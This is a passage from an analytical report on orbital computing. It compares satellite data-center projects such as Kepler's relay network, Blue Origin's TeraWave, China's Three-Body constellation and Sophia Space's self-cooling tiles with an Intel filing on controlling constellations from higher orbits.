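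The proposal's figures are mostly about engineering difficulties rather than the network itself. Electronics that have to last for years must withstand 10 to 100 krad of radiation. A radiator near room temperature gets rid of 100 to 300 watts per square meter, so each kilowatt of computing needs 3 to 10 square meters of radiator. Naser and colleagues take these figures from earlier engineering references and report no simulations or experiments. They don't say how many satellites each layer would have, how high the MEO satellites would fly, how many LEO satellites each one would manage, or what the network would cost. They acknowledge that finding the best plan for a large network would take too much computation, and they suggest approximate methods but don't test them.

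Training large AI models in GEO looks like the weakest part of the plan, given the radiation there and the low data rates over that distance. Naser and colleagues would reduce the data sent there by training partly in LEO and sending up only the changes to the model.

Naser and colleagues put much more computing into LEO than Intel does. This allows quick decisions close to the phones, but it gives up Intel's main reason for having an upper tier, which is to keep thousands of short-lived satellites cheap. They explain better which decisions belong at which height, while Intel is more specific about when control should pass between the ground and space.

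In *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four constellations of eight satellites each at an altitude of 550 km. Each satellite sent 10 kilobytes of status data to a control center, which processed it for 20 ms and sent back an answer. The answers arrived sooner when the control center was in orbit than when it was at a ground station.

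The comparison favors the control center in orbit. Based on the coverage figures in the previous section, a ground station would have an average of only 0.5 of the 32 satellites in view, so most reports would have to pass through other satellites. A constellation with thousands of satellites and many ground stations would not have this problem. Sun and colleagues also suggest putting data centers in dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbits, which would normally be in LEO, so their result provides little evidence about control from MEO or GEO.

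### TeraWave, a commercial network in two layers

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, plans to build TeraWave, a network with satellites in both LEO and MEO. It announced the network on 21 January 2026 and applied to the FCC the same day, according to Via Satellite (2026). GeekWire reports that the company asked the FCC to waive several rules and planned to start launching satellites in late 2027.

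The network would have 5,408 satellites. SatNews (2026) gives the details of the two layers:

- **LEO:** 5,280 satellites at 520 to 540 km, which connect individual customers by radio at up to 144 gigabits per second.
- **MEO:** 128 satellites at five heights between 8,000 and 24,200 km, which provide the network's highest-capacity links.

Lasers would connect the LEO satellites to the MEO satellites, and the MEO satellites to optical terminals on the ground, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origins surprise TeraWave constellation jolts LEO broadband race*. Each terminal could send and receive up to 6 terabits per second, about as much as 42 LEO customers combined at full speed.

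GSMA's *TeraWave* reports a target of around 100,000 customers, mainly businesses, data centers and governments. TeraWave would connect the customers' data centers, which are on Earth, but would not do their computing.

Blue Origin describes the MEO layer as carrying data. According to the press release quoted in Advanced Television's *Blue Origin to build TeraWave constellation*, the two orbits are meant to link large hubs with scattered users, especially where fiber is expensive or slow to install. The release does not describe any role for the MEO satellites in controlling the LEO ones. TeraWave could therefore work much like MLSR when its LEO links were full, with the higher satellites taking some of the traffic from the lower ones, while software on the ground planned the routes.

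It would still be closer to Intel's design than any constellation now flying, because it would have the links that Intel needs. It would have about 41 LEO satellites for each MEO satellite, not many more than the 29 in Chen and Ekici's example. If a laser needed ten seconds per satellite, as estimated in the previous section, a MEO satellite would need only two lasers to reach all 41 every five minutes.

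To turn TeraWave into a network like Intel's, Blue Origin would have to put route-planning software on some of the MEO satellites and decide when they should take over from the ground. The lower MEO satellites would suit this best, because a command from 24,200 km takes about 79 ms to reach a LEO satellite directly below, roughly three times as long as one from 8,000 km. Intel's filing describes the takeover but doesn't include a design for the links. Blue Origin plans to build the links, but for a different purpose.

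Blue Origin may not be able to launch so many satellites. ISS Tracker quotes a skeptic who says there aren't even enough rockets to launch Amazon's constellation on schedule. Blue Origin disagrees and plans to use its own New Glenn rocket, which had flown only twice when the company announced TeraWave.

Blue Origin has also asked the FCC for permission to launch a much larger group of orbital data centers, called Project Sunrise. The project would place up to 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km, according to Behind the Black's *Blue Origin files FCC application for its own 51,600 data center*. Like most other data centers planned for such orbits, these satellites would presumably sell computing to users on Earth rather than run another constellation.

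Project Sunrise would send its data mainly over lasers and use radio for telemetry and commands. Its satellites would therefore need optical terminals on the ground or another network to deliver results to customers, and TeraWave is the obvious candidate for that network. If Blue Origin combined the two networks, the higher satellites would carry data for the computers below. Intel's design instead puts the computers in the higher orbit and the satellites that carry the data in LEO.

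## Satellites that already compute for other satellites

Kepler Communications, a satellite operator in Toronto, runs a small network of LEO satellites that both relay and process other satellites' data. A Falcon 9 launched ten of them on 11 January 2026, each weighing about 300 kg and carrying processors, terabytes of storage and laser terminals, according to the company's *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026). This is the closest system in orbit to the computing service in Intel's filing, because its main customers are operators of other satellites and sensors rather than computer users on Earth.

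### Kepler's ten relay satellites

The ten satellites carry 40 Jetson Orin modules between them, according to Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026). A Jetson Orin is a small Nvidia computer designed for machines such as robots and drones, and even the fastest version draws about 60 watts. A customer's job can run on one satellite or on several at once. If a satellite becomes unavailable, Kepler can move its jobs to the others.

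Each of Kepler's ten satellites has at least four laser terminals, according to *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online* (Nichols, 2026). If each satellite uses two terminals to connect to the neighbors ahead and behind, at least two are left for clients and the ground, or at least 20 across the network. Kepler planned to put the satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit. If they were evenly spaced around a single ring 600 km up, they would be about 4,300 km apart.

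Kepler plans to launch more satellites in 2028, with lasers that carry up to 100 gigabits per second. It says these will extend its coverage to 95% of low Earth orbit. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding* that the company announced $430 million in new funding on 30 November 2026, bringing its total to more than $650 million.

### How a client satellite uses the network

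Large files can take days to reach the ground when a satellite has to wait for its operator's antennas. With Kepler's network, the data takes a different path:

1. The client's operator leases or buys computing hardware on Kepler's satellites and schedules laser links to move data in and out, as described in Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network* (2025).
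2. The client satellite points its laser at a Kepler satellite and sends its raw data.
3. A computer in the network processes the data, for example by running an AI model that looks for crop damage in pictures.
4. The result passes from one Kepler satellite to the next until it reaches one within range of a ground antenna, which receives it.

The client satellite needs a compatible laser, which most older satellites don't have. Kepler uses the laser standard of the Space Development Agency, the US military agency that buys LEO constellations. The satellite maker NanoAvionics will offer access to Kepler's network as an option, first on its MP42 satellites and later on smaller ones, according to Earth Imaging Journal.

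A customer can also put its sensor on a Kepler satellite. The Munich company OroraTech, which detects wildfires from space, has four heat sensors on Kepler's satellites. OroraTech (2026) promised a "thermal livestream" of the Earth, with the findings computed in orbit. In a June presentation, OroraTech's Rashkovetsky (2026) listed a first thermal product from the four sensors.

Kepler announced in August 2026 that the network was serving paying customers. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026) lists the customers' fields as Earth observation, tracking objects in space, intelligence and defense. It also lists the laser links Kepler has demonstrated between satellites (including some in different orbits), from a satellite to an aircraft, and down to more than ten ground stations on several continents. It gives no figures for how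 much computing customers use or how quickly they get results.

### Axiom's two nodes

Two of the computers on Kepler's satellites belong to Axiom Space, a Houston company that is building a commercial space station. Axiom agreed to buy these computing payloads from Kepler in 2025 and calls them orbital data center nodes.

Axiom describes the service on its web page *Orbital Data Centers*. A satellite sends raw data to a node, directly by laser or through a relay satellite. The node filters the pictures, picks out features or compresses the files, then sends the result to the ground or to another node. If the link to the ground fails, the node can store data, make some decisions itself and send alerts.

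Axiom expects military customers to use the nodes to combine data about possible threats from sensors in space and on the ground, according to Aviation Week's *Axiom Space launch data centers within Kepler laser relay network*. Neely (2026) reports in *The orbital computing business is sending less data home* that by October 2026, nine months after launch, both nodes were operating and the companies had moved an encrypted job onto them to prepare for a demonstration.

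Axiom also advertises that its data centers operate "beyond national jurisdictions". This is misleading because the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

### China's Three-Body Computing Constellation

China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation on 14 May 2025. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project, and the company ADA Space built the satellites. According to the developers, each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, and laser links between them carry up to 100 gigabits per second. Together, the 12 satellites have 30 terabytes of storage.

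The developers put the twelve satellites' combined computing power at 5 quadrillion operations per second, an average of about 417 trillion each. Some must be slower than 744 trillion, because twelve at that speed would reach almost 9 quadrillion. Zhejiang Lab aims for 1,000 quadrillion, which would take about 1,300 satellites at 744 trillion each or 2,400 at the current average. ADA Space plans 2,800 satellites in its own computing program, which began with the same launch.

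The satellites carry an AI model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zhejiang Lab has since reported that the satellites exchanged data by laser and ran AI models in orbit, including one that recognizes objects in satellite images. One satellite also has an X-ray detector for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant explosions. Quick processing is useful because other telescopes have to turn toward a burst before it fades.

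Much of the Chinese constellation's reported work uses data from its own instruments, so it looks less like a service for outside clients than Kepler's does.

### A wildfire picture by three routes

*Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the European Space Agency, uses wildfire detection as one of its examples. The satellite in this example takes 40 seconds to photograph a square of land 290 km on each side. A three-color picture of that area at 10 m resolution takes up 2.5 gigabytes.

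Suppose a computer in orbit reduces this picture to a finding of 100 kilobytes, enough for a fire's coordinates and three cropped pictures, each 1 km across, so people on the ground can check for a false alarm. Weiss and colleagues estimate that the analysis takes about 362 billion operations per megabyte on average, so the whole picture needs about 900 trillion. A computer that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of the fastest Jetson Orin's peak rating, would finish in about 91 seconds.

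The table assumes that the satellite's own radio sends 50 megabits per second and that each laser link carries 2.5 gigabits per second. It does not include time spent waiting for a link.

| Route | Time | Data sent to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture by the satellite's own radio | 6 min 44 s, plus analysis on the ground | 2.5 gigabytes |
| Raw picture through Kepler's lasers | 16 s, plus analysis on the ground | 2.5 gigabytes |
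| Picture analyzed on a Kepler satellite | About 100 s, including analysis | 0.1 megabytes |

The radio route is slower than it looks because the satellite may first have to wait for a ground station and can send only one picture per pass. With Kepler, the alarm could arrive less than two minutes after the laser link starts.

But the relay, not the computing, accounts for most of the time saved. If a laser ground station is free and the sky above it is clear, the raw picture reaches the ground in 16 seconds, and a large data center there could analyze it faster than a small computer in orbit. Kepler's planned 100-gigabit lasers would cut the transfer to less than one second.

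Computing in orbit does reduce the downlink capacity needed, in this case by a factor of about 25,000. This matters when clouds block the laser and only radio gets through, or when many clients share the same downlink. Neely points out that if launches and bandwidth keep getting cheaper, sending all the data down could remain cheaper.

The satellite could also analyze the picture itself. OroraTech's own satellites already detect fires on board (Pörtge, Bereczky and Gottfriedsen, 2026). The startup OrbitsEdge has designed a computer for such work that weighs less than 2 kg and needs 10 watts, according to Saxena's *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (2026). A client has a reason to send its pictures to another satellite only if the job is too big for its own computer or needs data from several satellites.

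Weiss and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A "scout" satellite takes coarse pictures and sends them to a "mothership" that follows in the same orbit. The mothership checks the pictures for signs of fire, then photographs those places in detail as it passes over them. The analysis takes only about 228 billion operations per second, but it has to finish before the mothership arrives.

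### Which tasks gain from processing in orbit

*Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (Singh, 2026) scores six kinds of computing from 1 to 5 on five criteria and takes the unweighted average. A task scores well if it tolerates delays and faults, uses data from space, produces a result much smaller than its input, and needs a lot of computing for each byte sent.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Analyzing radio signals picked up in space | 4.4 |
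| Building 3D maps from satellite pictures | 4.2 |
| Preparing satellite pictures for use | 4.2 |
| Running large language models on batches of requests | 3.2 |
| Training large language models | 3.0 |
| Monitoring satellites' health from telemetry | 2.6 |

The scores are Singh's own judgments, but he tested two of the tasks on public satellite images. In one test, he replaced batches of ten cropped pictures with simple outlines of the clouds in them. This cut each batch from 31 megabytes to less than 0.1, and the time to send it at 50 megabits per second from 5 seconds to about 0.014. In the other, he turned two pictures of Los Angeles totaling 306 megabytes into 1.57 megabytes of 3D data, although only about 11% of the area gave usable depth measurements. Neither test ran on a satellite, and the first relied on a cloud classification that came with the pictures, so the tests show how small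 the results can be but not how well a computer in orbit would produce them.

Telemetry came last, which matters for Intel's proposal because its control center would work mainly from telemetry. Status reports are already small, so processing them in orbit saves little on the downlink. But Singh's criteria are suited to tasks whose results go to people on Earth. He counts a need for quick answers against a task, whereas a control center that sends commands to satellites could benefit from being near them. His criteria also leave out redundancy, the best of Intel's stated reasons. The low score therefore removes one possible argument for control from orbit, but it doesn't show that such control would work badly.

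Weiss and colleagues conclude that data centers in space are technically feasible today but can't yet compete on cost with those on the ground. They consider orbital data centers promising for data that originates in space, and propose 200 computing satellites at 600 km, in 20 rings of ten, to serve other satellites and users on the ground. In their simulation, a message between two of these satellites took 63 ms on average and 122 ms at most. These delays are only a rough guide, because the simulation limited laser links to 3,000 km, while neighbors in an evenly spaced ring of ten would be about 4,300 km apart.

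They chose LEO partly because connections between many LEO satellites and a few relays in MEO or GEO are hard to schedule. Intel's upper tier would have the same problem.

The satellite operator Synspective plans to try processing its radar data with AI on a partner's satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*. Radar suits this approach because its raw data is bulky and takes a lot of computing to turn into a picture.

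### Are these data centers?

When Kepler's service opened, John Ruffolo, one of the company's investors, wrote that the "data centre in the sky" had become reality. Others see Kepler's satellites as ordinary satellites with processors on board. The trade publication DCD raised this objection in the title of an analysis, which follows "Orbital Data Centers" with the question "Or just distributed LEO compute?"

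Kepler's computing capacity is small compared with that of data centers on Earth, which supports the skeptics' case. Even if all 40 of its modules are the fastest version of the Jetson Orin, their combined peak is about 11 quadrillion operations per second. Three Nvidia H100 chips can do roughly the same when counted the same way, and a single server on the ground often holds eight. The 40 modules would draw about 2.4 kilowatts, while a large data center on Earth can use hundreds of megawatts.

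The operators reply that a data center is defined by how it works, not its size. Kepler's customers can rent computing when they need it, share the hardware securely with others and have their jobs moved if a machine fails, much as they could with a cloud service on Earth. Weiss and colleagues similarly liken each computing satellite to a pod, the smallest self-contained unit of a data center, which operators on the ground also add one at a time.

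Kepler goes further in a statement to DCD, calling computing in space "functionally limitless" (*Axiom Space purchases Kepler on orbit compute payloads*), but this is a sales pitch given the 40 small modules in orbit.

Nvidia, which supplies the chips, uses the term "orbital data center" in a way that can support either side of the question of whether Kepler's satellites qualify. Nvidia's *Space Computing* defines orbital data centers as satellites with "GPU-class hardware" that process AI jobs in space, and lists Kepler as a partner. But it associates the term with a much more powerful module, the Space-1 Vera Rubin, and presents the Jetson Orin as hardware for "orbital compute".

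The Three-Body constellation can reasonably be called an orbital data center, because computing is its main purpose. Kepler's satellites mainly relay data but also compute. Axiom's nodes only compute, but they are small payloads on someone else's satellites. None of them approaches the scale of AI computing that SpaceX plans with Starmind or Google plans with Suncatcher.

### None of them controls a constellation

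All three systems process data in LEO. None of their operators has announced that its system plans links and routes for another operator's constellation or takes over from a ground control center.

Kepler comes closest to scheduling a whole constellation from orbit, since it lists "autonomous network operations" among the uses of its computers. This could include software that manages Kepler's own network, but Kepler doesn't describe computers in orbit managing it. Sophia Space began testing software on Kepler's satellites in November 2026, but that software coordinates computing jobs, and the company has released no results, according to EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites*. Axiom suggests that AI models on its nodes could help satellites make their own decisions, which is also much less than scheduling a constellation.

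Collision avoidance may come sooner. The German startup Vyoma will put sensors that track orbital traffic on ten of the satellites Kepler plans to launch in 2028, Deutscher reports. Computers on those satellites could turn the sensors' observations into collision warnings within minutes. Operators would presumably still decide whether to move their satellites.

Kepler probably has enough computing power to plan routes for a constellation, but it doesn't have enough links to serve a large one. If its 20 spare laser terminals divided Starlink's 11,000 satellites among them and spent ten seconds on each, contacting every satellite once would take more than an hour and a half. SpaceX would also have to trust another company's hardware to command its satellites.

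An operator with a few dozen satellites could try the idea more easily. It could lease a computer on one of Kepler's satellites, keep a copy of its routes there and practice handing control from the ground to that computer. That would test the least certain part of Intel's design without a satellite in a higher orbit.

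## Sophia Space and Caltech's self-cooling tiles

Sophia Space, the startup testing its software on Kepler's satellites, also designs its own computers for orbit. They are thin tiles with solar cells on one face and a radiator on the other, and they cool themselves without pumps or fans. On 14 July 2026, Sophia and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) received US patent 12,679,564 for data centers made of such tiles. Sophia plans to process data for other satellites first and add capacity for users on Earth later, but it does not list running a constellation as a use.

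### From solar power to computing

The tiles grew out of Caltech's Space Solar Power Project, an effort to beam solar power down from orbit. The Donald and Brigitte Bren Foundation donated to the project in 2013, and ten years later the project sent power wirelessly from space to Earth for the first time, according to Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*. Sophia's chief executive, Rob DeMillo, says the math worked but the economics "didn't quite work out" (Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*).

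Leon Alkalai, who spent 32 years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, proposed using the power in orbit and sending down data instead of power. A JPL research program for high-risk ideas developed the concept. Alkalai founded Sophia in June 2023 to commercialize it, and the first patent filing, "Space Server Farms", followed that October. GeekWire reports that all seven inventors own shares in Sophia. The US government has certain rights in the invention because NASA supported the work.

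This history explains the tile's shape. A solar power satellite is a large, thin sheet that faces the Sun, and its back can radiate heat.

### Why heat is hard to shed in a vacuum

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a chip. A satellite has neither around it, so its heat can leave only as infrared light from its surfaces. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

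P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature.

The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hot radiator can be much smaller than a cool one. With an emissivity of 0.9, one square meter sheds 376 watts at 20 °C and 792 watts at 80 °C. A 700-watt Nvidia H100 would need about 0.9 square meters at the higher temperature. The radiator can't get much hotter than that, because it has to be cooler than the chip to draw heat from it. Modern AI chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, according to Forethought's *Will We Really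 Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

### The heat balance of one square meter

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. A flat, one-square-meter tile that faces the Sun and absorbs 90% of that would absorb 1,225 watts. Its solar cells turn part of this energy into electricity, which its chips turn back into heat. The data that leaves the tile carries away almost no energy, so nearly all 1,225 watts must leave as heat, whether or not the energy first powers a chip.

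If the whole tile has the same temperature and an emissivity of 0.9, it settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs:

- If both faces radiate: T = (1,225 / (2 × 0.9 × σ))^¼ = 331 K, or 58 °C.
- If only one face radiates: T = (1,225 / (0.9 × σ))^¼ = 394 K, or 120 °C.

Chips could run in the first tile but not in the second. Even in the first, a chip that slows down at 85 °C can be only 27 °C hotter than the tile around it.

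The example leaves out the infrared light that the Earth radiates. In a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 km, a tile facing the Sun would be edge-on to the Earth and would absorb roughly 50 watts of this light on each face, which would make the two-sided tile about 6 °C warmer. The University of Arizona's *Radiation-Hardened Nanophotonic Thermal Emitters with Spectral and Angular Selectivity* describes a coating meant to keep radiators from absorbing it.

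### What is inside a tile

Sophia's design improves on this balance by letting the two faces reach different temperatures. The patent application, published as *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), describes five main layers, starting from the sunlit side:

1. Solar cells.
2. A thermal break, which is mostly an empty gap between two thin plastic films.
3. A flexible circuit board with the processors, memory and power converters spread out sideways.
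4. A heat spreader, for example a sheet of graphite, that touches the hot components.
5. A radiator, for example of aluminum, which faces dark space.

In the application's example, the cells on a tile produce 259 watts. If the tile measures one square meter and the gap blocks all other heat, the sunlit face has to radiate the remaining 966 watts by itself. It would settle at 98 °C, close to the roughly 100 °C that the application gives for the solar cells. The dark face would radiate only the 259 watts from the electronics and settle at −6 °C, or about 5 °C with the Earth's heat added. Some heat would also leak through the gap and warm the dark face further.

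So most of the sunlight's heat never reaches the chips. But the tiles generate slightly less electricity, because solar cells work less well when hot. The electronics can even get too cold, and Aerospace America reports that Sophia sets aside some power to warm the batteries and memory.

These temperatures are averages over a whole face, but the heat comes from a few small spots. One Qualcomm processor card discussed in the application draws 25 watts and covers 51 square centimeters. If it radiated only from an area that size, it would reach about 280 °C. The heat spreader prevents this by carrying heat sideways to the rest of the radiator. With a 60-watt processor on each quarter of the tile, a graphite sheet 1 mm thick would keep the processors within roughly 10 °C of the radiator's coolest parts.

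### One meter or four inches across?

Published descriptions of the tile give different sizes. Payload and AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026) both list it as one meter by one meter by one centimeter. GeekWire describes "4-inch-square" tiles with four processors each, and its writer, Boyle, repeats the figure on his own blog in *Sophia Space wins a patent for cool orbital data centers*.

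The larger size must be right for a tile that powers itself. A four-inch square receives only 14 watts of sunlight, and at the conversion rate in the application, its cells would turn about 3 watts of that into electricity. Payload says each tile can power four Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which can draw a total of 240 watts. The 259 watts given in the application would just cover that. The application doesn't state a tile size, but its solar cell figures imply a square about 92 cm on a side. The four-inch figure may refer to a circuit board inside the tile.

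DeMillo's figure for a full-size array, about 2,500 tiles for one megawatt, is harder to match because each tile would have to produce 400 watts. That is 29% of the sunlight that hits it, a share only the most efficient and expensive solar cells can convert. At 259 watts per tile, a megawatt would take almost 3,900 tiles.

### From tiles to a data center

Tiles come in two kinds. Compute tiles hold processors and memory, while support tiles hold network switches and batteries. The application also describes a single tile that combines both, with three quarters for computing and one quarter for support.

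Alkalai told GeekWire that the tiles are connected only by optical fiber and that "only data is shared". Each tile makes its own power and sheds its own heat. But the published application lets batteries in the support tiles power other tiles when something blocks the sunlight. It suggests 100 watt-hours of storage, enough to run a 259-watt tile for 23 minutes. That would cover the time a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 km spends in the Earth's shadow, which is up to about 17 minutes per lap around one of the solstices.

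In the application's main example, the tiles form a square module 60 meters on a side that uses about one megawatt. A small conventional spacecraft at its center handles steering and communications, and electric thrusters fire for about 18 minutes a day to keep the module pointed at the Sun. One hundred of these modules would follow each other around the same orbit, about a kilometer apart, and operate as a single 100-megawatt data center. An operator could add or replace modules without shutting down the rest.

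The modules would fly at about 800 km and could send their results to Earth through communications satellites at 500 km. Like Intel's layout, this puts computers above simpler satellites, but the satellites would carry data for the computers instead of being run by them.

The application puts the 100-megawatt data center's performance at about 600 quintillion operations per second. That figure matches eight Qualcomm cards on every tile, which would not leave a quarter free for support. With six cards per tile, the total would be about 460 quintillion.

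Claim 1 of the published application covers a group of modules that communicate with each other, so it doesn't seem to cover a single tile on a customer's satellite. The granted claims may differ. Alkalai doesn't expect a dispute with SpaceX or Starcloud, because their designs don't appear to use passive cooling. He would rather license the tiles than keep competitors from using them.

### Tiles compared with a central radiator

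The usual alternative is to pack the chips together in the body of the satellite and pump fluid past them to separate radiators. Scientific American notes that large radiators add significant launch mass, but estimates of how much vary widely. According to Forethought, the radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while light carbon-fiber panels with fluid loops could reach about 175. Nobody has flown such panels at the size a data center would need.

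An operator would need about 18 kg of the station's radiators, or 1.4 kg of the lighter ones, to cool 240 watts of processors. The 1 mm graphite sheet in a one-square-meter tile would weigh about 2.3 kg without the aluminum. A 0.3 mm sheet would weigh 0.7 kg, but the processors would be about 26 °C hotter than the coolest parts of the radiator. The tile is therefore much lighter than the station's old technology but has no clear advantage over the best panels now in development.

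The possible saving is also limited. In Forethought's main scenarios, radiators make up 8 to 13% of an orbital data center's mass and less than 5% of its cost. Removing separate radiators would greatly improve the economics only if the most pessimistic estimate Forethought found, 60% of the mass, were correct.

DeMillo told Payload that a tile can use 92% of its electricity for computing, compared with 66 to 72% in systems with active heat pumps. This compares the tiles with an especially power-intensive kind of cooling. A heat pump uses electricity to raise the temperature of the heat so that a smaller radiator can shed it, whereas an ordinary fluid loop only has to keep the liquid moving. Forethought considered heat pumps and judged that their drawbacks outweighed their benefits. DeMillo's figure is also higher than the one in the patent application, which assumes that 80% of the solar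 power reaches the processors.

Tiles should handle failures better than fluid loops. A leak or a broken pump can stop the cooling for every chip on a loop, so engineers have to add spare pumps and separate loops. A tile has no pump to break, and a piece of debris that goes through one tile should leave its neighbors working. Sophia's operating system, SOOS, would then move the lost tile's jobs to other tiles. Surviving debris strikes matters for a module with 3,600 square meters of surface in a part of space that Forethought describes as among the most debris-ridden.

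But independent tiles also waste power. When a tile's chips fail, its solar cells and radiator go unused, whereas a central system could redirect that power and cooling to spare chips. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with H100s on the ground. At that rate, 43% would fail within six years, which is about how often Sophia expects to replace its hardware. Smaller chips that run cooler might last longer.

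The design also limits how powerful each chip can be. An H100 needs about as much power as three tiles produce, but the fiber between tiles can't carry power. Four of the fastest Jetson Orins together reach little more than a quarter of one H100's peak speed.

As a result, the chips in a large system would be far apart. On the ground, a modern AI server cabinet the size of a wardrobe holds 72 processors and uses about 120 kilowatts, with copper cables a meter or two long between the chips. Tiles with the same total power would cover about 460 square meters. The extra distance causes little delay, since a signal in fiber can cross a 60-meter module in less than half a microsecond. The difficulties are the number of fast optical links, which all use power, and the switches at the center of the module, which have to handle traffic from thousands of tiles.

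This network would suit running small models much better than training large ones. A model that fits on one tile could answer requests without using the links much. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, and in a data center of many modules, some of that traffic would also have to cross the kilometer-wide gaps between modules.

### Tests, funding and schedule

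In November 2026, Sophia Space (2026) announced that it had deployed SOOS in space for the first time, on several of Kepler's satellites. SOOS does much of what a technician would do on the ground. It assigns jobs, keeps individual chips from overheating, installs updates and works around failures.

The plan was to configure the software on six processors across two satellites, according to The American Bazaar. It would run in an isolated container (Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech*), which should keep a fault from spreading to Kepler's own systems. According to EconoTimes, Payload reported that SOOS ran on several processors on each satellite and moved between the satellites by laser, but Sophia's announcement doesn't confirm this. If SOOS did move, that would also be useful for controlling a constellation, because a control program would have to leave a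 failing satellite the same way. The test could not show whether the tiles stay cool, because the software ran on Kepler's computers.

Sophia had raised $13.5 million when it closed its seed round in early 2026. By November it had raised over $22 million and had a financing agreement with a company called SLI for up to $300 million, according to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026). The money raised so far is enough to build and test a few tiles, but a megawatt array would cost far more.

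| Date | Sophia's plan |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Build two tiles and begin testing them on the ground |
| 2027 or early 2028 | Fly one tile with four processors |
| 2028 | Start selling tiles |
| 2029 to 2030 | Test a constellation of four to six satellites |
| 2030s | Build larger arrays |

The first tile will fly on a Nova satellite from the manufacturer Apex. Reim gives the date as 2027 in *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat*, while Payload had earlier reported late 2027 or early 2028. The sales date seems to have slipped. In January 2026, DeMillo expected products to be available the next year, but by July Alkalai was talking about 2028.

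No tile has reached orbit yet, but engineers can test most of the cooling on the ground, in a vacuum chamber with cold walls and a bright lamp. Testing how a sheet of thousands of tiles unfolds is much harder on Earth, because gravity pulls on the sheet. Under a new agreement with Sophia, Caltech will research lightweight structures that unfold in space.

DeMillo told Payload that a 2,500-tile array should fit inside the nose of one Falcon 9. The volume looks manageable, since the tiles would take up only 25 cubic meters if folded perfectly flat. Weight is the tighter limit, because a Falcon 9 that lands its booster can lift about 17 tonnes to a low orbit, and less to a sun-synchronous one. Each tile and its share of the structure would have to weigh less than 7 kg.

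Sophia also calls its system "cost competitive" with data centers on Earth, according to The Star's *AI data centres in space?* (2026), but the article gives no figures to support this.

### Tiles on an upper-tier satellite

TILE is short for Thermal Integrated LEO Edge, and the design suits low orbits better than it suits Intel's upper tier. One square meter of ordinary radiator at room temperature can shed the heat of the few chips that plan routes, so a control satellite would hardly need self-cooling tiles. The satellite's lasers and radios would probably use more power than its computer. Sophia's tiles don't share power, so the satellite would need separate solar panels for the lasers and radios even if it used the tiles.

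Radiation is a bigger obstacle. Covering both faces of a one-square-meter tile with 10 mm of aluminum would add 54 kg, which is more than the aluminum needed to enclose a half-meter cube that could hold many more chips. Shielding only the four processors would add about 2 kg, but would make the tile thicker than its current one centimeter and leave gaps at the sides. In GEO, the tile would also need a battery about three times as large as the one in the patent application, because the Earth can block the Sun there for up to 70 minutes.

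Tiles make more sense for the computing service that Intel wants to offer to LEO satellites. Sophia plans a cluster of about 40 tiles that could fly near a customer's satellite. At 259 watts per tile, the cluster would have about 10 kilowatts. In LEO, it would be closer to the satellites that take the pictures and would need less shielding than in MEO. If an operator placed it beside a control satellite in MEO, the pictures would have to travel thousands of kilometers over a weaker link to be processed.

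## SpaceX's Starmind and Google's Suncatcher

SpaceX and Google plan to run AI in low orbit for users on Earth. SpaceX's Starmind would have up to a million satellites, and the US regulator approved it on 25 November 2026. Google's Suncatcher is a research project that would fly dozens of satellites within about a kilometer of each other so they could work as one computer. Intel's control satellites would need only a few chips each to plan routes. Starmind and Suncatcher need as many chips as they can power, so sunlight, heat and launch prices matter much more for them.

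### The AI1 satellite

Elon Musk presented AI1, the first Starmind satellite, in June 2026. It is 20 meters tall and 70 meters across with its solar panels open, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* that its computers use 120 kilowatts, with peaks of 150, and that SpaceX can fit the satellite with different chips.

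By late August the satellite design had grown to 75 meters across, with 175 kilowatts of power on average and 250 at peak, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026). By then SpaceX had chosen a space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 as the payload, which may explain the increase. On the ground, an NVL72 is a cabinet in which 72 AI processors work as a single machine.

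The June figures are physically plausible. Solar cells that convert 25% of sunlight would need about 440 square meters to supply 150 kilowatts. A radiator at 60 °C would need about 100 square meters to shed 120 kilowatts from both faces, ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth. Both would fit on a satellite of that size, but nobody has flown a computer that needs so much cooling.

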